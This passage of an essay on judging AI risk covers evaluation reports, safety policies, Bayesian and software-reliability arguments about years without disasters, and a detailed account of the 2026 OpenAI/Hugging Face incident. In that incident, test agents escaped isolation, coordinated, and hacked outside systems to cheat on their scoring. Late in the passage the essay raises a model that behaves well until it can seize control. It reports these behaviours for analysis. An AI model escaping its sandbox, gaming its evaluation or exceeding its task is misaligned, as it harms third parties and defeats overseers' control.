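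Published test reports were also incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. None fully described its elicitation or specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

The missing details can matter because a different question format can reveal progress that the reported scores don't show. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, in a format with one correct choice per question. When the test's makers required models to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

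Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic says it can't specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but it doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

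Unlike a fixed list of tests, an argument can be adapted to new elicitation methods, but it also gives the company more room to choose its evidence after seeing the results. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and says the best solution would probably be for third parties to judge the arguments. Its policy requires it to publish risk reports, which it aims to have outsiders review. According to Anthropic's record of changes, an April 2026 revision also lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, request such a review.

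The European Union's code of practice has more specific requirements for elicitation. The Future of Life Institute reports that signatories' methods must match those of likely misusers, minimise deception by the model, and suit the setting where people will use it. The code's examples include adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would struggle to claim that their elicitation was state of the art.

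The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) will often require signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This exception is sensible for a model that is plainly weaker than others already in wide use. If a model is near a danger threshold, though, its developer would have to know that the simpler test hadn't missed anything, and would usually find out by running the stronger test.

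The code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the Commission could enforce from 2 August 2026. California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, according to Stelling and colleagues. The fines make specific promises more credible, but they also give a company that fears them a reason to stay vague.

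The imaginary company could meet a more demanding standard with little extra work. Before its next test, it could publish the 57-hour forecast and the table of values that would reverse its decision, and commit to starting the upgrade if the new starting horizon is above 34 hours. Outsiders could then check whether it kept that commitment, even if no one ever observes the harm the upgrade is meant to prevent.

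## What the absence of observed disasters shows

Suppose the imaginary company postpones its security upgrade, releases the new model and goes a year without a serious incident. Some of its managers conclude that the evaluators exaggerated the danger. People make the same argument about the whole industry, pointing out that developers and researchers have warned about dangerous models for years and the disasters they warned about haven't happened.

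This argument does refute the claim that a disaster within the year was nearly certain. How strongly it counts against a more modest warning depends on how likely a disaster would have been if that warning were right.

### How much one quiet year changes the odds

Let p be the probability, before the year begins, that the model is dangerous, and let q be the chance that a dangerous model leads to a visible disaster within a year. If a safe model never causes one, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a quiet year as

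p′ = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)].

With p at 10 per cent and q at 5 per cent, this is 0.095/0.995, or about 9.5 per cent. The probability falls only slightly because even a dangerous model would have had a 95 per cent chance of a year with no observed disaster. The table keeps p at 10 per cent and varies q.

| Yearly chance of a visible disaster if the model is dangerous | Probability of danger after one quiet year | After five quiet years | Quiet years needed to reach 5% |
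|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 74 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 7.9% | 15 |
| 20% | 8.2% | 3.5% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.1% | Below 0.001% | 0.3 |

A single year without a disaster halves the probability only if q is above about 53 per cent, and serious estimates can be far lower. The biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.5 per cent even if AI gained several worrying abilities.

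Sceptics can make a better case by looking for smaller harms. Minor attacks are usually more common than catastrophic ones, so a model that could cause a disaster should also cause minor attacks. If there were 20 minor attacks for every disaster, a q of 5 per cent would imply about one minor attack a year. A year without any would then lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

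But an attack involving AI is counted as one only if investigators recognise AI's role. If they recognise it in one such attack in ten, a year with no recognised case lowers the probability only to about 9 per cent.

Sceptics can also point to the number of warnings that no disaster has followed. Suppose evaluators have flagged ten models as each having a 5 per cent yearly chance of disaster, and each has been in use for a year without one. If the evaluators were right about all ten, there was a 60 per cent chance of no disaster. Someone who initially thought "right about all ten" and "wrong about all ten" equally likely should now give the evaluators a 37 per cent chance of being right. That is a real loss of credibility, although it would be smaller if the same safeguards protected all ten models.

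The sceptics reasonably object to warnings that give no value of q. If a developer says only that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, no number of years without a disaster can count as evidence against that statement. The statement may be a sensible trigger for safeguards, but nobody can score it as a forecast.

### What software engineers learned from failure-free running

Engineers faced a similar problem when computers began to control aircraft. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Running n copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by n, so the wait is 1.14 million years with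 one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For six programs from an earlier experiment, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together about once in 3.3 billion hours. But if the versions share weak points, joint failures might occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure in either case, so testers who assumed independence could overestimate the system's reliability more than 300-fold. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of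 a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

AI developers rely on layers of protection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes barriers along the whole chain of steps leading to severe harm, so that an attacker who gets past one should meet another. Multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail assumes that they fail independently, but one trick might get past several at once. A year without disasters is very weak evidence that the layers are independent.

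Aviation's target is far stricter than anything in the company's example. A 5 per cent yearly chance of disaster is roughly one disaster in 170,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. If engineers tested a hundred copies of a system with that failure rate at once, they would expect the first failure in about ten weeks. The company can't run such a test because the failure it cares about involves all the world's attackers and defenders, and there is only one world to observe.

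Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free period promises about the future. For an observer who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate and then sees a time t₀ without failure, the chance of a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After one quiet year, the chance that the next year is also quiet is therefore only 50 per cent, and it takes 19 quiet years for that chance to reach 95 per cent.

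This seems to contradict the earlier Bayesian example, where the chance of a disaster in the second year is below 0.5 per cent. The results differ because the earlier example assumed from the outset that the model was probably safe and that even a dangerous one would rarely cause a disaster, and one quiet year hardly changed either assumption. Littlewood and Strigini found the same with an engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure. The engineer can only make that claim by believing it before the test. The managers who cite their quiet year as proof of low risk are likewise mostly restating what they believed before it.

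Some regulators limit how much reliability can be claimed for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which safety analysts may never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower failure rate must have separate protection.

### Each new model restarts part of the record

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. To trust the repaired version, engineers have to run it for a long time without failure.

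AI developers rarely leave a model in place that long. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT, while the July versions stayed in Codex under the same names. A year of incident reports filed under one model name could therefore cover several systems.

If the company's year without a disaster covered four models for three months each, and one model's record is no evidence about the next, the current model has a record of only three months. With q at 5 per cent a year, that record lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent.

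Some of the evidence from earlier models usually does carry over to a new one, since the same staff use similar methods and safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini also show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no view about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten models without a disaster, this formula still gives about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh is a failure.

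They consider even this optimistic, because it treats the new product as another of the same kind. AI models can do more than their predecessors, so ten models that couldn't plan a serious attack provide almost no evidence about the first one that can. Engineers in other fields also build trust step by step, but they make small changes and leave each version in service long enough to collect a convincing record.

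### When protection works, the evidence disappears

The company's model also had safeguards during its quiet year. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would have a 50 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster. The safeguards either work well and cut the chance to 5 per cent, or do nothing, and the company considers both equally likely. After a quiet year, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10 to 7.5 per cent. The probability that the safeguards work, given that the model is dangerous, rises from 50 to 66 per cent.

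The absence of disasters is therefore evidence both that the danger is smaller and that the safeguards work better. A manager who notices only the first might remove the safeguards to save money, which in this example would raise the chance of a disaster in the following year from 1.5 to 3.7 per cent.

A hypothetical case shows how to learn more from a period without observed disasters. Suppose researchers use AI models to find two critical flaws in a programming language that runs a large share of websites. The language's maintainers release urgent fixes, but many people fear that attackers using AI will exploit the flaws before sites install them. Some large organisations temporarily restrict access to their sites. Five days later, nobody has reported mass exploitation.

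On its own, that outcome fits an exaggerated threat as well as it fits a successful defence. It also fits attackers who need more than five days, or whose intrusions nobody has noticed yet. But suppose attacks have succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher deliberately left vulnerable. The decoys act as a small control group. They show that the flaws are usable and that someone is trying to use them, which makes it more likely that the patches and restrictions prevented real damage. They don't show how much damage was prevented or whether the attackers needed AI.

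The spread of AI models could provide a larger comparison. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the most capable hacking models had so far mainly helped defenders, probably because access to them was restricted. At the time, models that anyone could download were less capable. If those models catch up and serious attacks don't increase, the claim that restrictions limited the damage will look much weaker. If attacks do increase, the restrictions were part of the reason there were fewer before.

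### The Hugging Face break-in as partial outcome data

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but didn't. Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters and provide evidence about some of the same causal steps.

The best-documented case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into both part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to break into either. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising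 an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish.

OpenAI brought in two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. The agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

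The damage was limited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

For the argument from silence, the incident settles one question: AI agents can break into a real company without human direction. Someone who had given that a 20 per cent chance should now treat it as a fact. It doesn't settle how often such events would turn into disasters, which depends on

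disasters per year = near misses per year × share that escalate.

One near miss in a year is statistically compatible with a long-run rate of about 0.03 to 5.6 a year. If 5 per cent of near misses (an invented figure) escalated into disasters, the disaster rate would be between roughly 0.1 and 28 per cent a year. More cases would narrow the estimate of the near-miss rate, and there have been some. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

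The second factor is harder to estimate. These agents were trying to get a better score, and agents trying to cause damage might have done much more with the same access. The scope METR agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether these agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover this question, although a full investigation could take weeks or months.

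Companies also have to notice near misses and report them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail. Hugging Face had already disclosed an attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. This case would therefore have been hard to hide completely, but a near miss that stays inside one company has no outside victim to report it.

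Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* emphasizes management and warns that inflated claims can obscure how AI is changing security threats. Better isolation may well have prevented the break-in. But even on this reading, the models were able to carry it out, and the reading supports the idea that controls partly explain the lack of observed disasters elsewhere. OpenAI's tests, like the decoy servers in the imaginary scare, show what happened where protection was weaker.

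### Whether earlier evaluations had predicted it

Epoch AI's article, published the day after OpenAI admitted its involvement, argues that the ability was predictable even though the details were not. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated corporate network. Irregular had seen Sol find new flaws in widely used software. METR's spring risk report had concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

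OpenAI's own assessment was less alarming. The GPT-5.6 system card came out on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. It reported that in testing, Sol and the smaller Terra were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

The break-in doesn't strictly contradict that sentence. A different, unreleased model was mainly responsible, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to Sol. Hugging Face may not have counted as a hardened target. The agents also pooled their work, and METR found that they reached milestones that none of them would have reached alone. Still, anyone who read the card as a limit on what OpenAI's models could do that week would have been badly wrong, because it covered the models OpenAI was about to sell and not the most dangerous one, which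 was running in its laboratory.

The evaluations were therefore a fairly good guide to ability but a much weaker guide to whether the break-in would happen. Nobody appears to have published a probability for a break-in of this kind, so there is no forecast to score. Epoch AI selected its supporting results after learning what had happened, so the match looks better than it would have in June. METR's conclusion deserves more credit because it came earlier and included motive as well as ability, but "plausibly" could mean a probability of 10 per cent or 60 per cent.

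### Disasters that leave no observers

Another argument would discount a clean record further, because nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this point about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions. Scientists estimate these risks from how often such events have happened, but humans could only have evolved on a planet whose history allowed it. Estimates based on that history will be too low for events that leave no observers.

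Applied to the company's example, the argument implies that a quiet year is no evidence about extinction. Every survivor sees a quiet year whatever the value of q, so the probability of danger stays at 10 per cent. The ordinary answer is almost the same when q is 5 per cent (9.5 per cent) but much lower when q is 50 per cent (5.3 per cent), so the disagreement matters when q is large.

Someone who survives twenty rounds of Russian roulette should suspect that the gun was empty, even though they couldn't have observed their own death. By the same reasoning, survival is some evidence of safety. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reasoning is right.

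The company doesn't need to resolve this for most of the harms it worries about. *Anthropic shadow*, a reference entry on the idea, limits it to events that destroy all present observers and prevent any future ones. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people, or a cyberattack that cost $1 billion, would leave billions of people to record it. If such events are missing from the record, it is more likely that nobody traced them to AI or that a company concealed them.

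The absence of these smaller disasters can also be evidence about the risk of extinction, if the route to extinction would normally produce them first. Misuse of biology might follow that pattern, with failed or limited attacks before a devastating one. But a model that behaved well until it could seize control would cause no smaller disasters beforehand, so years without an incident would provide very little evidence about that danger.
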